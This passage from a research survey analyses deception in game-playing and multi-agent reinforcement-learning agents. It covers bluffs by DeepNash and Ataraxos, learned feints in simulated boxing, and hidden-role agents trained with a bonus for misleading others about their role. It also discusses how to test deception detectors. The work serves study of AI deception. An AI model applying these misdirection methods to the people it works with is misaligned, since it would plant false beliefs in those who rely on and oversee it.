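where p is less than 1 and the belief after n gives the truth some probability. After a jack bets, the caller gives the jack 1/4 and the king 3/4. After a check, it would have given the jack 1. The equation holds with p = 1/4, so the bluff is deceptive, although the caller has made no error in its reasoning. Sobel notes that equilibria of this kind, in which an informed player randomises in a game of pure conflict, are typically deceptive.

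The definition is broad enough to include some concealment, because silence can be deceptive if the sender could have revealed more. But if the listener would believe the same thing after any message, no message is deceptive.

An action is damaging if another available action would have led the listener to a better decision. This definition does not fit a bet exactly, because Sobel assumes that a message has no direct effect on the listener's payoff, and a bet raises the stakes. Compared with a check, a bluff leaves the caller 2 chips worse off if the caller folds and 1 chip better off if the caller calls. At equilibrium these losses and gains cancel out, so the bluff is deceptive but does the caller no harm on average.

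### True statistics and false conclusions

In *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), the working paper that led to *A Theory of Deception* (2010), Ettinger and Jehiel instead define deception as choosing actions to induce mistaken inferences and take advantage of them, so it requires a listener that reasons from incomplete knowledge of the sender. In their main example, two players play this game twice. Each number is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

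| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 |
| B | 5.5 | 0 |

If both players are fully rational, they randomise in each round and the row player wins about 7.8 in total. Ettinger and Jehiel say neither player is deceived in this case, because each expects exactly the mixture the other plays.

They then suppose that half of all row players are rational and half are "coarse", meaning that they know only the column player's average behaviour. The column player knows how often each type of row player chooses each row, but only as an average over the two rounds. In the resulting equilibrium, the coarse type plays U twice, while the rational type plays U and then D. The column player therefore expects the rational type to play U half the time in either round. On seeing U in the first round, it assigns the coarse type a probability of

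(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

The column player now expects U with probability 5/6 and chooses R, the best reply to that expectation. The rational row player plays D and wins 7, for a total of 12. The column player loses 10 on average, when it could have limited its loss to 7.8.

The column player learned every frequency correctly but mistakenly treated U in the first round as evidence about the row player's type, when both types always open with U. Ettinger and Jehiel relate this to the fundamental attribution error, a psychological bias in which people judge character from behaviour and neglect the situation. They also observe that in poker the best gains are thought to come from having a strong hand while others believe you are bluffing.

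### DeepNash's three bluffs

Stratego hides far more than one card, since each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag that the opponent tries to capture. The opponent sees where the pieces stand but learns what a piece is only when it fights. The stronger piece normally wins. The 10 is the strongest, but the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, captures it if it attacks first. Scouts are ranked 2.

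Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash entirely by self-play. Simple self-play tends to cycle around an equilibrium as each policy adapts to the other. To prevent this, they changed the reward to penalize an agent for departing from a reference policy and reward it when its opponent did so. Once the policies converged in this modified game, they became the new reference, and the process was repeated. DeepNash never calculated what its opponent's hidden pieces might be, and its reward did not refer to the opponent's beliefs. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon.

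Perolat and colleagues illustrate three bluffs from these games. In the first, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, as a player might with the 10. The opponent led the Scout to its Spy, attacked with the Spy, and lost it. In the second, DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10, and the opponent, apparently expecting a weaker piece, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, DeepNash brought an unrevealed Scout close to the opponent's 10, as if the Scout were the Spy. This helped DeepNash capture a 5 with its 7 a few moves later, before the 5 could capture and reveal the Scout.

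They say they use terms like "deception" and "bluffing" because a human observer might naturally interpret the play that way. Their accounts of what the opponents believed are also interpretations of moves. The first account is the best supported, since attacking with a Spy makes little sense unless the target may well be the 10. But the opponent could have held a correct probability and lost the gamble, like a poker player who folds to a bluff. In the second example, the 10 did nothing that a strong piece wouldn't do. The opponent's mistake resembles calling a bet from a player who holds a king, and it depends on other pieces having bluffed. In the third, the bluff depends on how easily the Scout could be mistaken for a Spy.

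*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who played DeepNash on Gravon did not know they were playing a program. They presumably guessed what a chasing piece was likely to be from their experience with human opponents. If those expectations were wrong for DeepNash, the extra confusion was incidental and did not affect what DeepNash learned, because it had trained only against itself.

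The evidence of concealment is clearer. In one position, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9, but its policy gave that move zero probability, likely because it would have revealed the 9. In another, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but none of its remaining pieces had been revealed, and it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%.

### Measuring the opponent's belief

An experimenter could replace these interpretations with separate measurements of the sender's policy and the listener's beliefs, as with the runner and the guard. To measure the policy, they would take the position in which DeepNash chased the 8, change the hidden identity of the chasing piece, and record the probability that DeepNash chases with each piece. Suppose a 10 and a Scout were equally likely beforehand, and DeepNash would chase 60% of the time with the 10 and 20% with the Scout. After the chase, an opponent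 that knew the policy would give the Scout a probability of 1/4, as with the jack after a one-chip bet. To measure the listener's beliefs, the experimenter could ask the actual opponent for its probabilities before and after the move, and compare them with those of the opponent that knew the policy.

Murphy (2026) remarks that some of DeepNash's moves look like bluffs, while others plausibly mix gaining material with gaining or hiding information in ways that are hard to quantify. Murphy's game, InfoChess, has no captures and measures players' beliefs directly. At the end of each turn, a player assigns probabilities to the squares where the opposing king might be, and scores the probability given to the correct square.

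Murphy tracks entropy, which measures how uncertain the player is about the king's location, and cross entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the true square), which measures how surprised the player would be to see the king there. For a player with correct probabilities, the two are equal on average. Hiding the king well raises both, but leading the player to a confident mistake raises cross entropy above entropy. The two stayed close in most matches but diverged against an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the difference between its own score and its opponent's.

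That agent benefited directly whenever its opponent gave the true square less probability, so it had an incentive to learn misdirection. But the network that supplied the opponents' beliefs had trained on games between simpler agents, and any unfamiliar king movement might have made its estimates less accurate. The gap would also not reveal an expected bluff, because the one-bet caller's probabilities are correct on average. An experimenter has to look at individual moves to detect that kind of bluff.

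### Stratego after DeepNash

Sokota and colleagues introduced a stronger Stratego system, Ataraxos, in November 2025 and described it further in 2026. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Its training cost less than $8,000 in computing, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side where good play requires more bluffing, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against top players.

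Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos has a network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements from this network and simulates the play that would follow each candidate move, using its own policy for both sides. These simulations include no information about Niemeijer's habits, so Ataraxos can't have tailored its bluffs to his misconceptions. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

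Players reported that Ataraxos moved in ways that made its pieces hard to identify, which suggests concealment. They also said that it used some bluffs less often than people do and made others that people consider far too risky. These are again observers' interpretations, but researchers could test them because Ataraxos's code is public, whereas DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works. Ataraxos's belief network could estimate what an opponent familiar with its policy should conclude from each move.

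Researchers also use the word "bluff" loosely in work on other games. *Bluffing in Scrabble* (2025) uses it for plays that induce false inferences, and constructs a position where the best strategy is to make such a play with some probability, even against a perfect opponent. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, apply it to a move by Obscuro, a program for a version of chess in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro's bishop took a defended piece, and the opponent could not safely recapture because Obscuro's unseen queen might have been protecting the bishop. The opponent's uncertainty about the queen was enough to make the move work, so the move may only have exploited partial observability.

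### Opponents that are still learning

While the caller is still learning, its belief reflects earlier play, and a bettor can profit from the delay.

Suppose that, in the game with a one-chip bet, the caller sees the bettor's card after every deal and keeps a record of past bets. The caller folds while less than a quarter of those bets were bluffs and calls otherwise. A bettor that knows this rule can bluff with every jack while the caller is folding, and earn 1 on every deal. While the caller is calling, the bettor can stop bluffing, and earn 2 with a king and −1 with a jack, or 1/2 on average. Measured against a quarter of all bets, the number of bluffs rises twice as fast while the caller is folding as it falls while the caller is calling, so the caller is folding in a third of the deals. The bettor wins an average of (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 of a chip per deal, twice as much as at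 equilibrium.

Over the whole match, this bettor still bluffs with one jack in three, and one bet in four is still a bluff, so its totals match equilibrium play. Its timing differs, because it bluffs only when the caller's record leads the caller to trust bets too much.

Ahmadi and colleagues study this kind of deception in general. They define a deception bonus as how much more a player can earn from the best sequence of actions against a particular learner than from the best fixed mixed strategy announced in advance. Their main learner plays whatever would have done best against all the opponent's past actions. In one of their games, the sender chooses a or b, and the learner gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, or gets a tiny reward for sitting out. A sender that announces a fixed mixture can earn no more than 0. But if the sender alternates b, a, b, a, the learner sits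 out when the counts are level and guesses b when b is ahead, which is exactly when the sender plays a. The sender therefore wins about every other round for as long as the game lasts.

In random games with payoffs between −1 and 1, the average bonus was much larger when the players' interests were opposed than when their payoffs were unrelated. The bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Some games offered no bonus, for example because one action was best for the learner whatever the sender did. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately optimal sequence is NP-hard, although the alternating example shows that a profitable one can be very simple. A reinforcement learner might not discover such sequences, since it may have to accept a poor reward now to shape its opponent's later play.

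In Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, the learner's error never corrects itself. Two agents each adjust an action to reduce their own costs, without knowing the formula for those costs. Each one makes small random changes to its action and infers from the resulting costs which direction is better. One agent, the deceiver, also receives noisy information about the other's random changes and adds matching changes to its own action. The victim then attributes to its own changes some of the effects that the deceiver caused. Its estimate of the slope of its cost becomes

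(true slope) + c × Γ × (effect of the deceiver's action on the victim's cost),

where Γ measures how closely the leaked signal tracks the victim's changes and c is how strongly the deceiver copies them. (With several dimensions, Γ is a matrix.) Since the same error enters at every step, more experience does not remove it, and both agents settle near a different point from the ordinary equilibrium.

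In an example where two agents shared two resources, the deceiver obtained the leaked signal 75% of the time and reduced its long-run cost from about −8.1 to −9.3. The deception stopped working if the signal arrived one step late, or if the victim secretly redrew its random change after the leak. The victim was misled about the effects of its own actions, not about a hidden card or piece. Tang and colleagues programmed the copying rule, so no agent learned it from reward.

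## Feints in fighting and team games

A boxer starts a punch at the opponent's head, the opponent raises both gloves, and the boxer pulls the punch back and hits the body. The unfinished punch is a feint, the visible start of one action, meant to draw a response that helps another action succeed. A feint misrepresents what the player will do next, unlike a poker bluff, which misrepresents a card the player already holds. A feint also works only if the opponent takes some action, such as guarding the wrong place, while a bluff with a weak hand works by making the opponent fold.

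A feint takes time and commits the body to a movement. The boxer cannot throw a real punch during the feint, may be hit, and has to bring the arm back before striking with force. A poker player who bets on a weak hand loses the extra chips only if the opponent calls, but the boxer uses time and effort however the opponent responds. Feints are therefore easier to investigate than messages that take no time or effort to send, because a movement that wastes time needs some explanation. The explanation may still have nothing to do with the opponent, as with the coin collector's step to the left.

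### Spending on the wrong target

Economists have worked out when such waste pays. In the model that Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, analyse, an attacker divides one unit of resources between two targets, and only the attacker knows which matters more. The defender receives a signal indicating which target is getting more, and then divides one unit of its own. If only one target matters to the attacker, the attacker's payoff is

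x − [p(x) y₁ + (1 − p(x)) y₂].

Here x is the share the attacker sends to the real target, and p(x) is the probability that the signal points there. The defender sends y₁ to the real target if the signal points to it and y₂ if it points to the decoy, so the bracket is the expected defence at the real target. Resources sent to the decoy reduce x, so they help the attacker only if they draw away more defence than they take from the attack. If the defender received no signal, the attacker would send everything to the real target.

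The best kind of feint depends on how much the signal reveals. Hendricks and McAfee take p(x) = x as the dividing line, meaning that a target that gets 70% of the resources attracts the signal 70% of the time. If the signal is noisier than that, the attacker always sends most of its resources to the real target and a smaller amount to the decoy. If the signal is more revealing, a small feint doesn't fool the defender. A large one would also fail if the attacker used it every time, because the defender would learn to guard the target the signal didn't point to. The attacker therefore randomises, sometimes sending everything to the real target and sometimes sending more than half to the decoy.

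Their equations give these results for an attacker that cares about only one target:

| Signal | Attacker's share at the real target | Defender's share where the signal points | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost pure noise | Nearly all | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| p(x) = x | Any split does equally well | All | 0 |
| Almost perfect | All, or just under half | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, attacking with everything earns 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. A feint also earns about 1/4, because it leaves just under half of the attacker's resources at the real target, where the defender has kept only a quarter of its own. Secrecy helps the attacker when the signal is almost pure noise, but once the signal is fairly revealing, the attacker gains from making it more revealing, because a slight majority at the decoy is then enough to produce the wrong signal.

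Hendricks and McAfee use the 1944 Allied landing in Normandy as an example with a noisy signal. The Allies invented an army opposite Calais, with inflatable tanks and real radio traffic, and 19 German divisions stayed at Calais after the landing. Their example with a revealing signal is an American football play in which almost the whole team acts as a decoy. The offensive line and running backs all move one way, while the quarterback pretends to hand over the ball and then jogs the other way with it.

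The defender also has reason to keep watching the signal because decoys use up the attacker's resources. In a game of pure conflict where messages use no resources, the listener ignores them at equilibrium. If the defender here ignored the signal, the attacker would stop using decoys, and the signal would become worth following again.

A feint in this model does not always create a false belief. If the defender cares only about its average result, the attacker feints just often enough to make the signal uninformative, which is half the time when the signal is almost perfect. The defender's belief about the real target then stays at its starting value after every signal, as it does with pooling, so the feints conceal the target without pointing to the wrong one. Against a more cautious defender, which prefers to spread its resources, the attacker feints less often. The signal then remains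 informative on average, and each successful feint moves the defender's belief away from the truth.

### Naive players

Lies about a plan can also work when messages don't directly affect payoffs, if some players are naive. Hendricks and McAfee's analysis prompted Vincent Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), which adds players with limited rationality to a game of pure conflict with such messages. According to Hendricks and McAfee, a fully rational sender in this game can lie and sometimes fool even a fully rational listener.

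For example, suppose every attacker announces one of two targets, and 60% are too naive to lie. A defender that knows this should guard the announced target even if all the other attackers lie, because the announcement is still true 60% of the time. The other attackers can therefore lie every time and always win. The defender is right about the population but cannot tell which kind of attacker it faces.

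Naive defenders alone would not have this effect. If most defenders believed every announcement and all attackers were rational, the attackers would lie to exploit the believers, and a rational defender would go to the other target. Self-play may produce both naive attackers and naive defenders, since agents often train against older versions of themselves. A feint could therefore increase an agent's reward in training by beating those versions, even if the latest opponent has learned to ignore it.

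### Making a feint from half a punch

In these models, a decoy is one of the attacker's options from the start. An agent that controls a body has to find a movement that looks like an attack and leaves it ready for another. In *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, Liu and Peng (2024) gave agents in a simulated boxing game ready-made movements of this kind.

Liu and Peng divide an attack into stretching out, making contact and retracting. The body passes through roughly the same postures on the way out and on the way back, so a program can play part of the movement forwards and then backwards without an unnatural jump. They call the results palindrome-directed templates. One template starts a punch, stops before contact and reverses it. Another does something similar with part of the retraction. A third joins matching postures from the way out and the way back, removing everything in between,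 including the contact. They started with 22 boxing behaviours from the animation library Mixamo, which together contain more than 250 full-body actions.

The Dual-Behavior Model joins a feint to the real attack. The program chooses an attack with a high reward, then searches backwards for a template that leads from the agent's current posture to the posture where that attack begins. A feint that ends with the left foot forward cannot precede a punch that starts with the right foot forward. The timing also has to satisfy

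end of opponent's defence < real punch lands < opponent's next punch lands.

If the feint is too short, the opponent is still defending when the real punch arrives, and if it is too long, the opponent hits first. In Liu and Peng's example of a successful feint, a false punch to the head makes the opponent raise their guard, and a hook then lands at the waist.

Two additions to the reward help the agent choose feints. One, the temporal term, gives small weights to rewards during the feint and large weights to rewards during the attack that follows, then adds a discounted average of later rewards. The short-term and long-term parts start with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The temporal term keeps the unrewarded feint from counting too heavily against the whole sequence.

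The spatial term compares how often each combination of situation and action occurs with and without the feint policy, and rewards a larger difference. Liu and Peng attribute this difference to deceived opponents departing from their usual actions. But the term measures how unusual the fight has become, not whether anyone holds a false belief, so a boxer that wandered into an unfamiliar position could also raise it. The temporal and spatial terms start with equal weights.

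Each feinting agent has a separate feint policy alongside its regular one. When a strong attack is physically possible but a poor choice under the regular policy, the agent simulates a feint followed by the attack and a few more steps. It also simulates the regular policy for the same length of time, then follows whichever sequence has the higher predicted reward. It later updates the feint policy with the rewards it received in the game.

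### Gains in the boxing ring

Liu and Peng tested the method in fights between two boxers and between two teams of three. They trained the boxers with MADDPG, which was also used in the physical-deception experiments, and with MASAC, MATD3 and MAD3PG. In each case, they trained everyone normally, then repeated the training with feints available to one boxer. Training lasted 75,000 game iterations for two boxers and 150,000 for six.

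Without feints, the two boxers ended with similar rewards under every method except MASAC, where one gained an unstable lead. When one boxer could feint, it gained a clear advantage under all four methods. In the team fights, the boxer that could feint earned much more than its opponents and its teammates. The teammates did not share rewards, so this was not a coordinated team feint like the quarterback's. Feints generally added less than 5% to the running time. Liu and Peng plotted the rewards as curves without error bars and counted only rewards from the game itself, not the temporal and spatial additions.

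A boxer with this feint system gets more reward than one without it. The designers built the movements and the search that joins them to attacks, while the agents learned when to feint and which feint to choose. The results therefore do not show that reinforcement learning would find feints unaided.

Even the usefulness of the deception is uncertain, because the feinting boxer, unlike its opponents, also had a second policy and could simulate several steps ahead. An experimenter could control for this by giving another boxer the same second policy and simulation, but with ordinary movements in place of the templates.

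The templates may also help by putting the boxer's feet and arms in the right place, regardless of what the opponent sees. The program chooses them because they lead from the boxer's current posture to one where a strong attack can begin. If half a punch chosen this way also happened to raise the opponent's guard, that would be incidental misleading.

Liu and Peng did not measure what the opponent believed or predicted. Their other main result is about exploitability, the amount agents could gain by switching to their best replies. In a test based on the AlphaStar game, exploitability was about 0.049 with feints and 0.097 without. They interpret the lower figure as greater diversity, but it does not show whether an opponent expected the wrong attack.

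### A test for a learned feint

To count as a learned feint, an opening movement should occur only when the opponent can see it, and it should raise the opponent's prediction error before the real action begins.

The check on visibility requires training from the start against an opponent that cannot see the opening, as with the robots that were blind to blue light. In Liu and Peng's game, the simulator tracks when a boxer is performing a template, so it could show the opponent a boxer standing still until the template ends, then show the real attack. If the boxer still chose half-punches as often, they would probably be useful for changing its posture. If it no longer chose them, their value must have depended on the opponent's response.

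The opponent might make that response without predicting anything, for example by reflexively raising its guard whenever a glove comes near. To measure prediction, an experimenter could train a small network to infer from the opponent's internal activity where the opponent expects the next real punch to land. The prediction error is then −ln(probability given to the real target), the measure of surprise that Murphy used in InfoChess.

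Suppose the opponent considers the head and the body equally likely targets, so its error is ln 2, or about 0.69. The boxer then feints at the head, which lowers the opponent's probability for the body to 0.2 and raises its error to 1.61 before the hook to the body begins. For comparison, the boxer should also throw the same hook after an equally long pause without a feint. Otherwise the experimenter might mistake the effect of waiting for the effect of the feint.

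The timing of the measurement matters because any surprising punch raises the error once the punch starts. The experimenter also has to look separately at the punches that turn out to be feints, because an average over all the punches that begin this way can hide the effect, as it can with expected bluffs.

In Hendricks and McAfee's model, some feints leave the defender's belief unchanged. These would pass the visibility check and fail the prediction-error check, which is the expected result for concealment. A movement that raises the prediction error but continues against a blind opponent is incidental misleading.

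### Boxing, fencing and tennis without templates

Recent systems let simulated athletes and robots choose their movements more freely. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to box by self-play and then ran the policies on two real robots. The robots first learned to copy about 30 minutes of movement based on recordings of professional boxers. A neural network compressed these skills into 32 numbers, and the fighting policy chose those numbers instead of controlling all 29 joints directly. This let the robots explore tactics without constantly falling over. In simulation, the policy won 76% of bouts against one trained by simple self-play.

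Yin and colleagues report slips, counters and rhythmic footwork, but no feints. They also do not measure what one robot expects the other to do. A slip avoids a punch and a counter responds to one, so neither is a feint. One of their performance measures is the share of attempted strikes that land with enough force. If that measure counts unfinished punches as attempts, a robot that feints often might score worse on it.

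If a feint did appear, it might be imitation, because the training rewards movements that resemble those of the professional boxers, who may have feinted in the recordings. Imitation is clearer in *VirtualFencer* (2025), which generates fencing bouts from strategies extracted from videos. Its fencers can provoke an opponent and pull away, but this tactic came from human fencers. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), two copies of a policy kept up rallies of up to 25 shots. The paper leaves training them to compete for future work, so neither player yet has a reason to disguise a shot.

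RoboStriker would suit the visibility check, because each robot receives the position of the other's fists relative to its own torso as a separate input. An experimenter could blank out that input for one robot and retrain both. But that robot could not defend itself against ordinary punches either, so its opponent might stop feinting merely because plain attacks were enough. Hiding only the early part of each punch, up to the point where a feint turns back, would be better. Feints merely copied from the recordings should survive this change, because the reward for resembling professional boxers does not depend on what the opponent sees.

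## A hidden-role game in which agents were rewarded for misleading

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded agents for misleading in a game inspired by Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, where some players secretly belong to a hostile side. With such a reward, an experimenter knows that training favoured misleading. When the reward depends only on punches, chips or captured pieces, the experimenter has to work out afterwards whether the agent learned to mislead.

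### Six agents and a general

The game Rescue the General has three teams. Blue tries to rescue a general, red tries to kill the general, and green harvests trees. The experiment used four blue agents, one red and one green. The agents' roles are hidden, and each agent sees only the part of the map around it. Blue earns reward for rescuing the general, while red earns reward for killing the general and loses points if blue succeeds. Green earns reward only for harvesting trees, so what happens to the general doesn't affect its reward.

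A blue agent therefore has to work with agents whose roles it doesn't know, one of whom is an enemy, and judge them by the few moves it sees. The green role makes this harder, because an agent that ignores the general could be a harmless green agent or a red agent waiting to act.

### Bayesian belief manipulation

Aitchison and colleagues' bonus for misleading, called Bayesian belief manipulation, uses a model of what other agents believe. For each listener, the agent goes through these steps:

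1. It estimates what the listener thinks the agent itself can see. Because vision is limited, this may differ from what it really sees.
2. From this estimate, it predicts how likely the listener would think each action is if the agent were red, green or blue.
3. It keeps a running estimate of the probability that the listener gives to each role.
4. When it acts, it calculates the ratio ρ by which the action should change the listener's belief in its true role.
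5. It receives a bonus of −log ρ.

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, give the ratio in a form that amounts to

ρ = π_true(a) / Σ P(z) π_z(a).

Here π_z(a) is the probability of action a that the listener expects from role z, and P(z) is the probability the listener currently assigns to that role. The denominator is the probability of the action averaged over all roles.

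Suppose a listener believes that a red agent is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The listener expects a green agent to harvest 50% of the time and a red or blue agent to harvest 10% of the time. The average, weighted by the listener's beliefs, is 0.18, so if the red agent harvests a tree, ρ is 0.1 / 0.18, or 0.56. The listener's belief in red falls from 0.2 to 0.11, and the agent earns a bonus of 0.59. If the agent instead makes a hostile move that the listener expects from red 30% of the time and from the others 5% of the time, ρ is 3. The belief in red rises to 0.6, and the agent loses 1.10.

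The bonus is closely related to Skyrms's measure of information. The listener's new belief in the true role is ρ times the old one, so −log ρ is the negative of the information that the action carries about that role. The agent earns a positive bonus exactly when its action misinforms the listener about the true role, whichever false role gains probability and even if the mistake does not help the agent.

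Sane and colleagues call the method myopic because it computes the bonus separately at each step. This is only partly fair, because an agent trained on the undiscounted sum of its bonuses over a game has a reason to plan ahead. The intermediate beliefs cancel in that sum, leaving the log of the listener's first belief in the agent's true role minus the log of its final belief. The agent therefore benefits from planning to make the final belief low, but the sum doesn't reward it for winning.

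The formula also relies on red's estimates of blue's beliefs, so if red's model of blue is wrong, red can earn bonuses without misleading anybody. Aitchison and colleagues therefore needed a separate measure of what blue actually inferred.

### What the bonus changed

The experiment had two groups of four training runs. In one group, red received the bonus with a weight of 0.5, and in the other no agent received it. Blue's predictions of the other agents' roles were the measure of belief.

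| | Red with bonus | Red without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's average probability for the true role | 0.617 ± 0.08 | 0.707 ± 0.07 |
| Red's average score | −7.21 | −8.71 |

According to Aitchison and colleagues, a blue agent that knew only the number of agents on each team would average 0.659. On these figures, observing an unrewarded red helped blue, but observing a rewarded red left it worse off than observing nothing.

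The evidence for the second claim is weak. The two ranges, 0.537 to 0.697 and 0.637 to 0.777, overlap, and both include 0.659. If the margins are standard deviations across the four runs, the rewarded group's average is about one standard error below 0.659, and the gap between the two groups is about 1.7 standard errors. That gap makes it somewhat more likely that the bonus reduced blue's accuracy, but confirming this would take more runs.

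The baseline needs checking too. A blue agent that knows the team sizes gives each of the other five agents a probability of 1/5 of being red. If it only has to distinguish red from everyone else, and its own role counts as a sixth, certain answer, the geometric mean of its probabilities for the truth is

(1 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2)^(1/6) = 0.659.

If counting has to distinguish all three roles, the same calculation gives (1 × 0.6³ × 0.2²)^(1/6), or 0.45. Comparing the trained agents with 0.659 is fair only if their figures also ignore the difference between green and blue. If their figures cover all three roles, blue did much better than counting even when red had the bonus.

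If blue's accuracy really was below the baseline, that would also mean its model of red was out of date or poorly trained, since a listener with an accurate model does not lose accuracy on average. This could have happened because blue was still training alongside red when the experimenters recorded its accuracy.

Red's score improved by 1.5 points but was strongly negative in both groups. The improvement is consistent with red benefiting from blue's confusion. But the bonus also penalises red for openly hostile moves, and a more cautious red might have done better for reasons unrelated to blue's beliefs.

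### Red did not learn to mislead without the bonus

Red agents trained only on the game's own reward did not learn to mislead. This is one of the experiment's most useful results, because hidden roles, limited vision and a direct conflict of interest seem to give them every incentive to do so. If the improvement in red's score was real and came from misleading, these agents failed to learn a strategy that would have raised their score.

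The delay between a deceptive act and its reward may be the reason. Harvesting a tree early in the game helps red only if blue lets it get close to the general much later. Training has to connect that success to the harvest across many unrelated moves, while the bonus arrives as soon as red acts. Skyrms and Barrett's simulated monkeys learned to lie without any bonus, but each successful lie was rewarded in the same round. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent also learned to send misleading messages using only its ordinary reward, but its teammates' policies were frozen. In Rescue the General, blue kept learning, so a disguise that worked at one point in training might have stopped working before red could learn its value.

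*Hidden Agenda* (2022) describes a similar game in which one impostor hides among crewmates. With small modifications, standard reinforcement-learning agents reached three different equilibria. In two of them the crewmates won, mainly by completing tasks or by voting out the impostor, and in the third the impostor won by freezing or voting out all but one of the crewmates. An impostor can win in this way because the crewmates don't know who it is, so its success does not show that it gave them false beliefs. (*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this kind of training to language models playing Among Us.)

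Sane and colleagues' method, D-BOS, is a compromise between rewarding deception and leaving the agent to discover it. It also models how each action changes listeners' beliefs, but a second network learns how much future game reward the agent can expect from each set of beliefs. The method projects the beliefs several steps ahead and adjusts the policy towards actions that lead to valuable beliefs. The reward does not specifically favour true or false beliefs, so an agent can learn to obscure its role among enemies and make it obvious among allies.

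They report that D-BOS outperformed both Bayesian belief manipulation and PPO, a standard training method, in hidden-role games, with the largest gains where agents had both allies and enemies. This suggests that an ordinary agent may fail to influence beliefs even when it would help. But a higher score does not show that D-BOS agents misled anyone, since some of the gain could come from being clearer to allies. In most of their games, the method uses the agent's own observation in place of the listener's, which is a rough substitute when the two see different things.

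### Why did green look deceptive?

Green had no bonus and no interest in the general, yet by the same measure it appeared more deceptive as training went on. A likely explanation is that red was imitating green.

The earlier example shows how this could happen without any change in green. At first, the listener expects red to harvest 10% of the time. When a green agent harvests, ρ for its true role is 0.5 / 0.18, or 2.78, and its deception score is −1.02. The listener's belief in green rises from 0.2 to 0.56. Suppose red then starts to imitate green and harvests 40% of the time. Once the listener has learned this, the average probability of harvesting is 0.24, so ρ for the same act by green falls to 2.08 and green's score rises to −0.73. Harvesting is now weaker evidence of green, so the listener's belief in green rises from 0.2 to only 0.42, while its belief in red rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

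The reverse happened in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*. An agent with a largely fixed deceptive route was effective at first because its observer had trained only on honest routes. Over 400 episodes, the observer learned the route and became better at identifying the real goal, so the agent appeared less deceptive although its behaviour had hardly changed.

Green may also have adapted. If it was worse off when mistaken for red, it had a reason to avoid moves that had come to look like red's, for example by harvesting when nobody was watching or by staying near blue agents. Blue would then have had less reason to think green was green, and the score would have risen again. Green's behaviour would have depended on its effect on blue's beliefs, but green would have benefited from blue not holding the false belief that it was red. Making blue less sure of green's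 true role would have been a side effect, so this would not be misdirection either.

An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by saving green's policy and the listener's model early and late in training, then scoring each policy with each model. If the early policy scores as highly as the late one under the late model, the change in how the listener reads green explains the increase. If the late policy scores higher than the early one under the early model as well, green's behaviour has changed. The experimenter would then need to find out why, for instance by retraining green with listeners that cannot see it. Without such a comparison, a change in the listener's reading is the better explanation because it doesn't require green to have changed its behaviour.

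### Agents that should fail the test

An experimenter can check a test for deception on agents that were rewarded for misleading others, just as a laboratory checks a medical test on samples known to contain the disease. If the test finds no deception in these agents, a negative result on other agents means little.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack suitable examples for evaluating such detectors on language models. They distinguish three kinds of deception: passive, such as a stick insect's camouflage; conditioned, a learned or instinctive response; and tactical, which depends on what the deceiver thinks its target believes. A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door, and its owner may think it needs the toilet. The dog may be trying to create that belief, or may simply have learned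 that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

The same doubt applies to a red agent trained with the bonus. The bonus was calculated from a model of the listener's beliefs, but the trained policy might just harvest trees whenever a blue agent is near. An experimenter could test this by placing the red agent beside a blue agent that already knows for certain that it is red, and checking whether it still harvests trees. The red agent is still a known case of misdirection as defined at the start, because it learned its behaviour for the effect on belief, but it is not a known case of tactical deception. A test designed for one may therefore fail on the other.

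*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also points out that Bayesian belief manipulation needs discrete actions and observable belief states, and that these conditions do not hold outside such games. A test that works on red may therefore not work on agents in other environments.

The usual control with a blind listener also needs to be changed so that it removes the modelled listener rather than the real one, as Aitchison and colleagues did in their group without a bonus. If the experimenter blinded the real blue agents but left the bonus unchanged, red would still earn it for misleading the listeners in its model, and so might learn the same behaviour.

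### Training agents to hide a goal

Other researchers have also trained agents to deceive. *AI Deception* divides their methods into those that make an agent's goal ambiguous and those that present a false one, roughly concealment and misdirection. A test for misdirection should give different results for the two.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice to hide its goal without any model of an observer. Alice maximised

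reward + β × I,

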